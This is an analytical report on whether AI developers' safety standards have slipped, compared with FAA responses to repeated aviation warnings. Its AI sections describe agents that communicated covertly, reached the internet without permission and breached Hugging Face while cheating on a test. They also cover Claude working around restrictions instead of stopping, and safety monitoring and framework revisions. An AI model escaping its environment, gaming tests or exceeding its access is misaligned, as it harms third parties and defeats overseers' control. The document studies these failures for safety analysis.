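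Few studies separate the effect of escaping harm from the effect of escaping punishment. A near miss usually brings neither harm nor punishment, while an accident tends to bring lawsuits, bad publicity and pressure from regulators as well as injuries. Airlines that improved after accidents may have learned from the harm or responded to the pressure. People are also more inclined to blame a decision that ended badly, a tendency called outcome bias, which makes the two effects even harder to separate.

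A better test would vary harm and punishment independently:

| | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| **No harm** | Typical near miss | Fine for a violation that hurt nobody |
| **Harm** | Accident without consequences for the firm | Typical accident |

If people took more risk after every harmless failure, even when penalised for it, a false sense of safety would probably be the cause. If a penalty removed the effect, regulators could prevent it by penalising dangerous conduct before anyone got hurt. Dillon and Tinsley showed that information about near misses can change choices when incentives stay the same, and the studies of pulp mills and workplaces showed that enforcement can change conduct without an accident. Near misses and enforcement therefore both seem to influence behaviour, but these results do not show which would have the stronger effect at an AI company.

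### Messages that help people recognise a near miss

Managers can weaken the near-miss effect by changing what people pay attention to. *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* analysed a database of anomaly reports from NASA's unmanned missions and found that people reported near misses at a higher rate when the organisation emphasised safety more and when more was at stake in the project. The two factors reinforced each other.

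A higher rate of reports could just mean more things were going wrong, so the researchers also ran laboratory experiments. Participants were better at telling a near miss from a success when the organisation emphasised safety or the project's stakes were high. Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers (2014) also studied messages as a remedy in *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects*. Messages are an encouraging option for AI developers because they cost far less than a new testing programme.

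Something similar may work for gradual cheating. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *The slippery slope is all downhill* reports that, in *The Slippery Slope*, putting people in a more vigilant frame of mind reduced the effect by making them less likely to justify small lapses. The researchers advise managers to define misconduct clearly.

Tests of these remedies have mostly measured what people notice or whether they commit small acts of dishonesty. The NASA studies measured whether people recognised or reported a near miss, but not whether managers then delayed a project or paid for a repair.

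## Evidence on whether AI developers' standards have fallen

In 2026, OpenAI staff noticed AI agents breaking restrictions about six weeks before the agents broke into another company's systems. Training and testing continued regardless. This is probably the best-documented case of tolerated misbehaviour at a leading AI developer, mainly because OpenAI later published a detailed account.

Safety frameworks are better evidence of whether standards have fallen than one incident is, because developers publish them and researchers have collected the old versions, so they can be compared over time. One incident cannot show that standards have fallen, since OpenAI might have acted the same way a few years earlier.

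### What OpenAI's staff knew before the break-in

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training new research models and testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. Agents that were supposed to work separately found ways to communicate, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. The timeline below comes from OpenAI's technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary OpenAI published the same day.

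| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unapproved message board, and agents reaching the internet | Training continued |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to agents using a message board during a test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service | They took the service offline, fixed the known weakness and rebuilt it |
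| 7 July | | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–21 July | A new alert led OpenAI to its own agents | It stopped the tests, told Hugging Face and made the incident public |

According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or understand why communication between the agents mattered. Yet one team had seen the board in May, and other responders had traced an alert to it only eight days earlier. The leaders treated the outage as a security flaw, and tests resumed two days later.

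OpenAI admits more in the summary, where it writes that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, than in the technical report, where it writes that they "could have".

The sequence resembles the one at NASA, but it is less clear that anyone had come to regard the misbehaviour as normal. The decision of 27 June may show that some staff had, because they knew that agents were breaking a restriction and let them continue. OpenAI describes that decision in one sentence and gives no reason for it. The rest of the record fits structural secrecy better, since different people each knew part of what was happening.

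The industry had also seen this type of failure before. Some of the 44 cases of agent misbehaviour that METR had published in May 2026 involved escapes from test environments. The Decoder notes that OpenAI was among the companies that had given METR models and information. OpenAI therefore had some reason to take an escape seriously, even one that had not yet hurt anyone.

Cost may also have played a part. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, such as major training runs. OpenAI also estimates that its new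 monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. That gives a developer in a race a reason not to monitor tests that seem safe, although OpenAI does not name cost as the cause.

### What the outside investigators could examine

Almost everything known about these decisions comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues worked mainly with data from 7 to 13 July, after the early warnings. Their agreement with OpenAI covered how the agents behaved, but excluded how well the safeguards worked, how good OpenAI's own investigation was and whether its planned fixes were adequate. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

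The investigators also had far more material than they could read and delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues say they did not notice it lying to them or misleading them, but could not rule it out.

OpenAI's admissions are fairly credible because they embarrass the company. But readers can't check what it left out, including why staff let the June test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company, so internal records may eventually provide this information.

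### How OpenAI changed its framework in 2025

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and specifies the safeguards a model needs once it reaches them. The lower threshold is "High" and the upper one is "Critical".

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* saying that it may lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

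These conditions may restrain OpenAI less than they seem to. A second dangerous model adds less risk when people can already use the first, so the worse a rival behaves, the easier it is to argue that weakening OpenAI's safeguards would add little risk. The requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the rival also doesn't limit how far OpenAI may fall below its own earlier standard. Still, the duty to announce the change is valuable, because outsiders would know about it and could object.

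Fortune (2025) reported another apparent loosening. OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium risk", but would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable safeguards. The two rules are hard to compare because OpenAI used to rerun its capability tests with the model's safeguards in place, whereas it now rates the model's capabilities and judges separately whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI called the old method flawed, and it may well have been, but the new rule relies more on judgement because it requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk without setting a numerical threshold.

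OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules and misuse investigations. It moved nuclear and radiological risks to a lower tier for further research and gave less priority to safety drills.

Other changes made the framework stricter. OpenAI made AI self-improvement a separate category and began studying whether models might undermine their own safeguards. It also introduced formal reports on capabilities and safeguards and noted that these paralleled Anthropic's policy, which shows that competitors can also raise a developer's standards.

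OpenAI said it revised its Preparedness Framework because it had learned from a year of using such frameworks, its next models would need real safeguards, and it was releasing models more often and so needed faster tests. It also mentioned the growing number of developers. Its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), emphasised a sharper focus and stronger requirements, which is a fair description of some of the changes but not all.

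In the framework, OpenAI anticipated part of what happened in 2026. It warned that models able to get past its test environments and monitoring could make every other risk harder to control. The framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour before any large-scale internal deployment of a model with High cybersecurity capability. A test may not count as deployment, so OpenAI did not necessarily break this rule in July. But this gap shows why a company's strict written rules are only partial evidence that it is strict in practice.

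### Revisions at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' safety frameworks, commitment by commitment. The table gives the results for the three leading developers. "Loosened" includes commitments that a developer removed or moved to another document.

| Revision | Loosened | Tightened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 |
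| OpenAI, April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 |

Across all twelve revisions in the study, about three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments loosened them. Including new commitments, and treating them all as tightening, lowers that share to 48%. Even on this more generous count, loosening made up 65% of the changes in Anthropic's version 3.0 and 71% of those in OpenAI's revision.

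*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which was updated after the revision, reports that Anthropic gave up its commitments to pause unilaterally in version 3.0. Zhu confirms that Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened them. Pausing alone puts a developer at the greatest disadvantage when its rivals carry on, so a company would be likely to abandon this kind of promise if the third view is right.

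Anthropic also dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It moved its commitments on security audits into a separate compliance document, so they may have lost little force. The next revision, version 3.1, was much smaller, with five substantial changes. Anthropic published a marked-up copy showing them all, which it had not done for version 3.0.

Google DeepMind made one of its thresholds vaguer in version 3.0 of its safety framework. The old threshold referred to AI that substantially sped up AI research, and gave doubling the pace of 2020–2024 as an example. The new one gave only "historical rates" as the comparison. A threshold without a number or a fixed period is harder to enforce, although DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Version 3.1 tightened more commitments than it loosened, so the loosening was not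 a steady trend across the industry.

Developers were also less open about weakening their commitments than about strengthening them. Their own accounts failed to identify 70% of the weakened commitments clearly, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. Zhu argues that structural secrecy can explain why announcements are incomplete, but not why they leave out weakened commitments more often. One would expect this pattern if developers describe their policies favourably to outsiders, although Zhu does not claim that anyone hid changes deliberately.

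The counts need some caution because Zhu gave trivial and vital commitments equal weight and counted changes that went both ways as loosenings. Excluding those mixed changes lowers the overall share from 75% to 70%. Zhu used versions of Anthropic's Claude to help with the first classification and to check its reliability, but no second person independently checked the results. Most importantly, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out, a company might simplify its public document while making its internal practice stricter.

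Law can also restore what a voluntary policy leaves out. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework* would remain the foundation of its approach. But the *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risk tiers for "harmful manipulation", which is close to the persuasion risk that OpenAI had stopped tracking a year earlier.

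### What developers tightened after the incident

OpenAI's response in the summer of 2026 disrupted its own model development. It stopped all work on the main model involved, paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also began requiring its reasoning monitors for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. According to Axios, it delayed the release of its next model, Astra, but a version called GPT-6.2 Astra was on the market by mid-November.

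One new rule addresses the mistake of 27 June. When the monitors raise a severe alert, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas NASA put it on those who wanted to delay the night before Challenger's launch. If the new rule had covered the June alert, staff would probably have had to stop the test, because the alert was real.

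But OpenAI did not fully keep to the order set out in its framework. In April 2025, it said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. By August 2026, it thought Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity, but the 2025 version was still in force. OpenAI then promised a revision.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI followed the framework's instruction to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company paused many of Astra's workloads and set stricter security requirements, but allowed some training and testing that met them. Defenders could call this compliance, since OpenAI had by then specified new safeguards, though critics could answer that it wrote them under pressure, when it already had the model. OpenAI had also said only that Astra "may" be at the Critical level, so the evidence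 does not establish a breach.

Anthropic also tightened its rules after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping, the company reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension is a strong counterexample to the idea that developers ignore failures that cause little harm. However, Anthropic had already disclosed by late August that its models had broken into real systems during testing, so it did not suspend access at the first warning.

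The published reports are themselves a sign of higher standards. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* points out that no rule required OpenAI to reveal as much as it did.

Some products have also become safer in ways that outsiders can measure. Transluce, an independent AI evaluation lab, tested chatbots on 690,853 simulated users in distress, according to Platformer. Older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google explicitly endorsed suicide in 2% to 3% of cases, but the companies' current models never did. OpenAI's GPT-4o encouraged delusions in 82% of chats, compared with about 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

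Standards rose in at least one area where failures had been common. Platformer attributes the improvement to public concern and a series of lawsuits over users' suicides, and concludes that technology companies improve their products more readily when someone might sue them. The timing fits that explanation, but the study did not test it, and better training methods may also have helped.

### What staff say about their employers

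Several safety researchers have complained about falling standards after leaving OpenAI. Jan Leike, who had led its alignment work, resigned in May 2024 and said the company was putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. Daniel Kokotajlo said he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly, and William Saunders testified to a US Senate subcommittee. Barkett and colleagues say that several such accounts describe standards slipping as successive releases caused no visible harm.

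This is close to Vaughan's theory, and the witnesses saw the company from inside. But they knew one another's public criticisms, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent accounts would be. Barkett and colleagues suggest placing such accounts on a timeline with policy changes and rivals' releases, which could show whether people complained about the same decisions.

Current staff have raised concerns too. In July 2026, nearly 1,400 technology employees, including OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in the most advanced AI. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that "no lab has a robust solution". He also wrote that his company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

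People who had simply got used to the danger would be unlikely to sign such a letter. The signatories' request for a coordinated slowdown fits the third view better, since it suggests they think a company that slows down alone will fall behind. Some investors instead accused the leading companies of seeking rules that would protect them from competition.

A dispute in October 2026 raised a different concern, about whether staff can speak freely. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026), the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

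The three researchers rejected this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. The researchers also feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

The public evidence does not show who is right. A company can have good reasons to protect secrets, even from an evaluator it works with. But in either case, the dismissals could make other staff more cautious about reporting problems, because they may not know exactly what they are allowed to disclose. Aviation's reporting scheme reduces this doubt by setting out in advance which reports it protects.

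### Whether the changes look like learning or normalisation

Barkett and colleagues propose a test of whether such changes show developers learning or normalising deviance. If developers are learning, their revisions should follow new safety information and qualify or strengthen their thresholds. If they are normalising deviance, their revisions should follow competitive events, make the language more permissive and entrench clauses about rivals.

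Applied to the main changes, the test gives mixed results:

| Change | What it appears to respond to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Experience, faster releases and more rivals | Signs of both |
| Google DeepMind, versions 3.0 and 3.1 | No clear trigger | Undecided |
| Anthropic's framework, February 2026 | The cost of pausing alone | Probably competition |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | New laws | Neither |
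| OpenAI's pause and monitoring rules, summer 2026 | The break-in and Astra's capabilities | Learning |
| Anthropic's suspension of internet access, October 2026 | Unintended actions on real websites | Learning |

The clearest pattern is that developers loosened long-term promises before the summer of 2026 and tightened daily practice after it. OpenAI, for example, could be more careful with its test environments than it was a year earlier and still have a policy that lets it lower its standards when a reckless rival does.

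Dates alone cannot show whether competition prompted the doubtful revisions, because rivals release models so often. If major releases happened at random, at an average of two a month, the chance of at least one in the 30 days before any given date would be 1 − e^(−2), or about 86%. Most revisions would therefore come within 30 days of a rival's release even if competition had no influence on them. Researchers would need to test whether revisions come soon after releases more often than chance predicts, and a dozen revisions are too few for that.

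Another problem with the test is that a revision it counts as "normalisation" may be evidence for the third view instead. A developer that loosens its policy because a rival has moved ahead is responding to incentives, as the third view predicts. Under normalisation in Vaughan's sense, standards would slip after a run of uneventful releases, whether or not a competitor had done anything.

The results for "learning" are also ambiguous. In May and June, OpenAI's staff had private evidence that agents were breaking restrictions, and the company changed little. In July it had similar evidence, but another company had been harmed and the public knew about it. OpenAI paused training within weeks. The difference suggests that information alone was not enough to prompt a strong response. But the July incident was also much more serious, so OpenAI might have reacted strongly even if the incident had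 stayed secret.

The test also covers only published changes, whereas much of the drift at NASA happened in routine reviews. The equivalent evidence at OpenAI would be the on-call staff's notes from 27 June, which might show whether they thought the agents' behaviour was harmless, had seen it too often to worry, or did not want to lose the test.

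## How aviation regulators handled repeated warnings

Like OpenAI in 2026, regulators may need a shock before they act. If they act only after deaths, a long run of small failures will not bring the correction that optimists expect. Aviation is a good test of this, because official investigators have often established what the FAA knew before an accident and how it responded.

| Case | Early warning | Effective action | Delay | Deaths in between |
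|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-10 cargo door | Door failure, June 1972 | Binding order, March 1974 | 21 months | 346 |
| Southwest's missed inspections | Airline's disclosure, March 2007 | Proposed fine, March 2008 | 12 months | 0 |
| Boeing 787 batteries | Fire, January 2013 | Grounding, January 2013 | 9 days | 0 |
| Boeing 737 MAX software | First crash, October 2018 | Grounding, March 2019 | 4½ months | 157 |
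| Boeing 737 MAX door plug | Blowout, January 2024 | Grounding, January 2024 | 1 day | 0 |
| Helicopters near Washington's airport | Near miss, 2013 | Route closure, early 2025 | About 12 years | 67 |

Most of these cases are famous because they went badly, so they cannot show how often the FAA ignores a warning. In a typical year the agency issues hundreds of binding orders to inspect or repair aircraft, mostly for faults that have not killed anyone. The cases do show what the agency knew when it waited, and they suggest why it sometimes acted sooner.

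### The DC-10's cargo door

The McDonnell Douglas DC-10, a wide-body airliner, had a rear cargo door that opened outwards. A handler could force the door shut so that it looked locked even though its latches had not fully engaged. As the plane climbed, the air pressure inside could then blow the door off. The hold would lose its air at once, and the pressure in the cabin above could break the floor between them, where the cables to the tail ran.

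Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* reports that a cargo hatch blew off during certification tests in 1970 and that the FAA ordered a correction. In June 1972 a door came off an American Airlines DC-10 near Windsor, Ontario, at about 11,750 feet. Part of the floor collapsed and damaged the controls, but the pilots used the engines to steer, and all 67 people on board survived.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents but cannot order the FAA to act, recommended a door that could not appear locked unless its pins were in place, and some way to protect the floor from a sudden loss of pressure. FAA staff drafted an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect or repair a type of aircraft. According to Design News' *Designed for Disaster* (2009), the FAA's administrator then spoke to the president of McDonnell Douglas's Douglas division, and their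 agreement cut the process short.

Instead, the company sent airlines service bulletins, which explained how to modify the door but did not legally require the change. The FAA's history of the case calls this unprecedented for such an urgent problem. It also describes fierce competition among McDonnell Douglas, Boeing and Lockheed in a market that many people thought was too small for three wide-body models. A public order to fix the door could have hurt sales.

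On 3 March 1974 the same type of door came off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 soon after it left Paris. The floor collapsed and cut the control cables to the tail, and the crash killed all 346 people on board. The FAA issued a binding order within 96 hours. It gave airlines 30 days to make wiring changes that McDonnell Douglas had already described in bulletins dated October 1972 and August 1973 (FAA, 1974).

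However, an order in 1972 might not have saved the Turkish plane. The plane's records showed that McDonnell Douglas had fitted a support plate to stop handlers forcing the door shut, but investigators found no plate on the door. An airline that trusted those records would have believed it had obeyed the order. The FAA's history does not settle whether an order would have prevented the crash. But a binding order can bring inspections as well as paperwork. After the crash, the NTSB (1974) noted that the FAA had started an immediate surveillance programme for the door modifications.

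The French investigators recommended binding orders whenever safety was at serious risk, "whatever the financial repercussions". In 1975 the FAA ordered stronger floors for wide-body aircraft from four manufacturers. It later changed its design rules to require new airliners to survive the sudden opening of a hole of up to 20 square feet, about the size of the DC-10's door.

After these changes, the FAA did not check the cargo doors of other airliners for similar weaknesses until two accidents in early 1989. In one, a door tore off a United Airlines 747 near Honolulu and nine passengers died. The NTSB partly blamed Boeing and the FAA for the deaths because they had responded too slowly after a door opened on a Pan Am 747 two years earlier.

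### Southwest Airlines' missed inspections

In 1988 an Aloha Airlines 737 lost a large part of its fuselage in flight, and one person died. The FAA later ordered airlines to inspect older 737s regularly for cracks. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed these inspections on 46 aircraft.

FAA policy required Southwest to ground the planes, but the FAA's principal maintenance inspector for the airline encouraged it to use a voluntary disclosure scheme that would spare it a penalty. *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008), an audit by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General, estimates that the planes carried 145,000 passengers on 1,451 flights over the next eight days. When Southwest finally inspected the planes, it found cracks in five.

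Two FAA inspectors exposed the case. One of them, Bobby Boutris, was watching maintenance work at Chicago's Midway airport one night when he saw a Southwest plane under repair for a crack and discovered that it was overdue for inspection, according to AviationPros' *FAA Blasted on Safety* (2008). He later learned that the airline had already told his supervisor.

One of the two whistleblowers had been warning the FAA about Southwest's compliance since 2003. After he spoke up about the overdue planes, someone made an anonymous complaint against him. The FAA kept him off oversight work for five months while it investigated the complaint, which it never substantiated. The supervisor admitted letting the planes fly, and the FAA only moved him to another office.

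The disclosure scheme resembled non-punitive reporting, but it shielded Southwest from a penalty for a fault that nobody had corrected. The FAA was supposed to waive the penalty only after an airline offered a comprehensive solution. The inspector general found that Southwest had violated four safety directives eight times since December 2006, and that the FAA had kept accepting the airline's proposed solutions. Southwest's manager for these disclosures was a former FAA inspector who had taken the job two weeks after leaving the agency. At the FAA, he had reported to the supervisor who now accepted the disclosures.

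The Daily Herald reported that both whistleblowers said the FAA treated airlines as "customers". The inspector general largely agreed, and traced this to a 2003 initiative that defined the FAA's customers as the companies and people who asked it for services. He also found that inspectors had not completed 21 key inspections at Southwest for at least five years.

The FAA's own reviewers knew by April 2007 that the supervisor had let the planes fly despite the missed inspections, but the agency did not begin enforcement action against Southwest until November. It proposed a $10.2 million fine in March 2008, a month after a congressional committee asked the inspector general to investigate. Political attention seems to have prompted the FAA to act, since the internal findings had not and no one had died because of the missed inspections.

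Southwest settled for $7.5 million, which could double if it failed to make certain improvements, AviationPros reported. Its planes had made 59,791 flights without the required inspections, so the fine came to about $125 per flight. The settlement also set 13 extra requirements for the airline's procedures, organisation and training, according to FlightGlobal. These requirements and the threat of a doubled fine may have mattered more than the $7.5 million.

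The FAA also promised its own reforms, including a faster route for inspectors to raise concerns, stricter ethics rules and a requirement that senior airline officials make the disclosures, according to Defense Daily. But it refused to rotate supervising inspectors between airlines and only partly accepted a proposal for an independent body to investigate its employees' safety concerns.

Ten years later, the disclosure scheme again protected Southwest from penalties for a continuing violation. In 2018 the FAA learned that the airline often gave pilots the wrong weight and balance figures, which can make a plane dangerous to fly. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Has Not Effectively Overseen Southwest Airlines' Systems for Managing Safety Risks* (2020) counted more than 4,000 errors of at least 300 pounds between March 2018 and July 2019. The scheme required an airline to stop a violation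 immediately, but FAA inspectors accepted repeated disclosures of the same problem and closed their investigation without a penalty.

The FAA had relied on Southwest's own analysis, which rated errors below 1,500 pounds as a low risk. That rating may have been correct, and the number of errors was falling. But some errors were close to 7,000 pounds, and the airline's risk assessment had in effect replaced the legal standard. Whistleblowers in the same FAA office also alleged that officials had knowingly let Southwest act unsafely, according to the Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that handles such complaints. The 2008 reforms had changed the procedures more than the office's relationship with the airline.

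### The 737 MAX and the decision to keep flying

Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down in response to a single sensor. Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered it on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. According to FlightGlobal, the FAA responded on 7 November with a directive on how pilots should react.

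In early December 2018, FAA staff estimated that if Boeing left the software unchanged, a fleet of 4,800 planes would have more than 15 fatal crashes and 2,900 deaths over its 30-year life. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that the FAA still let the plane fly while Boeing worked on a repair, which the agency expected by July 2019. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more planes in the meantime. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people, and the FAA grounded the type later that month.

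The FAA's decision is easier to defend than the prediction of 15 crashes suggests, because it covered only the months before the repair, not 30 years. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 planes over 30 years is one for every 9,600 years of flying by a single plane. At that rate, a fleet of about 350 planes would have had roughly a 2% chance of a crash in the seven months to July. Officials may have thought this risk tolerable, although it is very high by modern standards.

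The estimate also depended on a guess that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. If ten in 100 failed, the chance of a crash before July would have been about 20%. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and considered the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed a reaction time of four seconds. The committee's staff found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test.

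In its defence, the FAA said it had used the analysis to confirm its decision to warn pilots (Roll Call, 2019). The agency's administrator told Congress that it had not known the root cause of the first crash, Lion Air's, but he later wrote that it did know after that crash that a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS. Ali Bahrami, the head of aviation safety, said that pilots were "part of the system" and that the FAA relied on them. Less than a month before the second crash, FAA officials described the first to congressmen as a "one-off".

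Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and its language about gambling with the public's safety is harsher than the FAA's documents require. But the documents are evidence that regulators sometimes wait even when they know about a danger. The FAA had calculated the risk, though badly. A 2022 National Academies review criticised the FAA's method, and The Columbian described how the method turned subjective judgements into very precise numbers.

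### Delegated certification and the 2020 law

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve much of the work on its behalf. This arrangement, called delegated certification, uses the people who know the design best, but they work for a company that wants to sell the plane soon.

Delegation can fail without anyone breaking a rule. In December 2018 Boeing told the FAA that its assessment of possible failures had not covered a single sensor giving MCAS false readings. Boeing maintained that this omission broke no regulation, and the FAA reached the same conclusion in its own review. If a model of plane could meet the rules and still crash twice in five months, enforcing those rules more strictly would not have been enough.

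Airlines can benefit from delegation too. Between 2014 and 2018 Southwest bought 88 used aircraft, mostly from foreign airlines. Private representatives of the FAA had to confirm that the aircraft met American standards, which normally takes three to four weeks. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General, the representatives approved 71 of the 88 on the day Southwest submitted them, and relied on the airline's summaries instead of examining the full records. Southwest then flew more than 150,000 flights on planes with deficiencies the representatives had missed.

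In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in response to the 737 MAX crashes. The law requires manufacturers to give the FAA full information about systems such as MCAS. It also gives the agency a say in which of the manufacturers' employees act on its behalf, and penalises managers who interfere with them. But Congress kept this delegation, because the FAA could not have replaced all those employees with its own staff.

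The next serious failure was in production. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 over Oregon. Boeing's workers had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without its bolts. Nobody died, but the next day the FAA grounded 171 planes with the same kind of panel. The blowout shows that better checks on designs cannot make up for poor checks on production. It does not show that the 2020 law had failed, because that law was mainly about design.

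The FAA also capped Boeing's 737 MAX production at 38 planes a month. This gave the company a stronger reason to improve than a typical fine, because a production cap costs money every month until the regulator is satisfied. In October 2025 the FAA raised the limit to 42, where it still stood at the start of 2026. By then it had also begun to let Boeing issue some of the final safety certificates for new 737 MAX planes again. The FAA had taken that task away in 2019, after the crashes, and returned part of it once it thought Boeing's work had improved.

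### Close approaches over Washington

On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and a regional jet collided about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter was following Route 4, an official path along the Potomac River that crossed the approach to one of the runways. The NTSB found that a helicopter at the route's maximum height of 200 feet might pass only about 75 feet below a landing jet. This helicopter was above the maximum when it hit the jet at about 278 feet.

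Michigan Public (2025), citing the NTSB's analysis, reported that the airport handled 944,179 commercial operations between October 2021 and December 2024. Planes and helicopters came close to each other 15,214 times in that period, or about once in every 62 operations. The count included aircraft up to a nautical mile apart, so most of these events were not near misses in the ordinary sense. But in 85 of them, or about two a month, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

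These close approaches were much stronger evidence of danger than the absence of collisions was of safety. That absence may have been reassuring, but 39 months without a collision can only rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above roughly one a year.

People at the airport had recognised this danger long before. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chair Homendy (2026) told Congress that a helicopter and a regional jet had nearly collided in the same area in 2013. A group of controllers from the airport's tower then proposed moving or closing that part of Route 4, and repeated the proposal in later years. The FAA did not act on it, and members recalled hearing little about why.

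The FAA missed several other chances:

- It rejected the controllers' request to mark danger spots on helicopter charts, on the grounds that "hotspots" referred to movements on the ground.
- It had to review helicopter routes every year, but could not produce records of any such reviews for Washington.
- Its software flagged 874 possible safety risks around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Its reviewers concentrated on whether anyone had broken a rule, and classified none of the events as a near collision.
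- In November 2024 it declined to require more aircraft to carry equipment that shows pilots the traffic around them. The NTSB's simulation suggests that such equipment could have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision.

An even older problem, overlapping radio transmissions, affected the last few seconds. The controller told the helicopter crew to pass behind the jet, but one of them pressed a microphone key at the same moment and blocked part of the message. In 1984 petitioners had asked the FAA to require radios that prevent this kind of interference. The agency issued equipment standards instead, but only one manufacturer ever gained approval under the standard for overlapping transmissions.

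People in the tower had adapted to the crowded airspace much as Vaughan describes. Controllers spoke of a "make it work" mindset. They often relied on visual separation, in which a pilot who can see another aircraft takes responsibility for avoiding it. Each time this worked, it became easier to expect it to work again. The tower's collision alarm could also be heard during 18 of the controller's radio transmissions in the half hour before the accident. Researchers estimate that 81% to 87% of such alarms are a nuisance, and controllers may learn to discount them.

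However, the controllers who proposed moving the route had not come to see it as safe. The FAA's managers, who were further from the danger, left it in place. This only partly fits structural secrecy, because the managers had received the proposals. Non-punitive reporting also worked up to a point. Controllers and other staff filed 520 reports about the airport between 2011 and August 2023, but the FAA's analysts did not recognise the risk of a collision. Some employees outside the tower feared retaliation, and one safety specialist refused to speak to investigators until she had retired.

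The FAA had no standard definition of when two aircraft were too close, so it could not easily compare Washington with other airports. Its managers could fairly argue that thousands of ambiguous events are hard to interpret without hindsight, but the FAA could have created a definition, as the NTSB now recommends. The NTSB listed the position of the route, the lack of regular reviews and the failure to act on earlier recommendations among the accident's probable causes.

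The FAA restricted the airspace immediately after the collision. On 14 March 2025, three days after the NTSB's urgent recommendations, it removed the dangerous part of Route 4 from its charts and limited the use of some runways when certain helicopters were nearby. The NTSB said these steps went further than it had asked. The FAA changed the route within weeks of the collision, although it had left the controllers' proposals unanswered for years.

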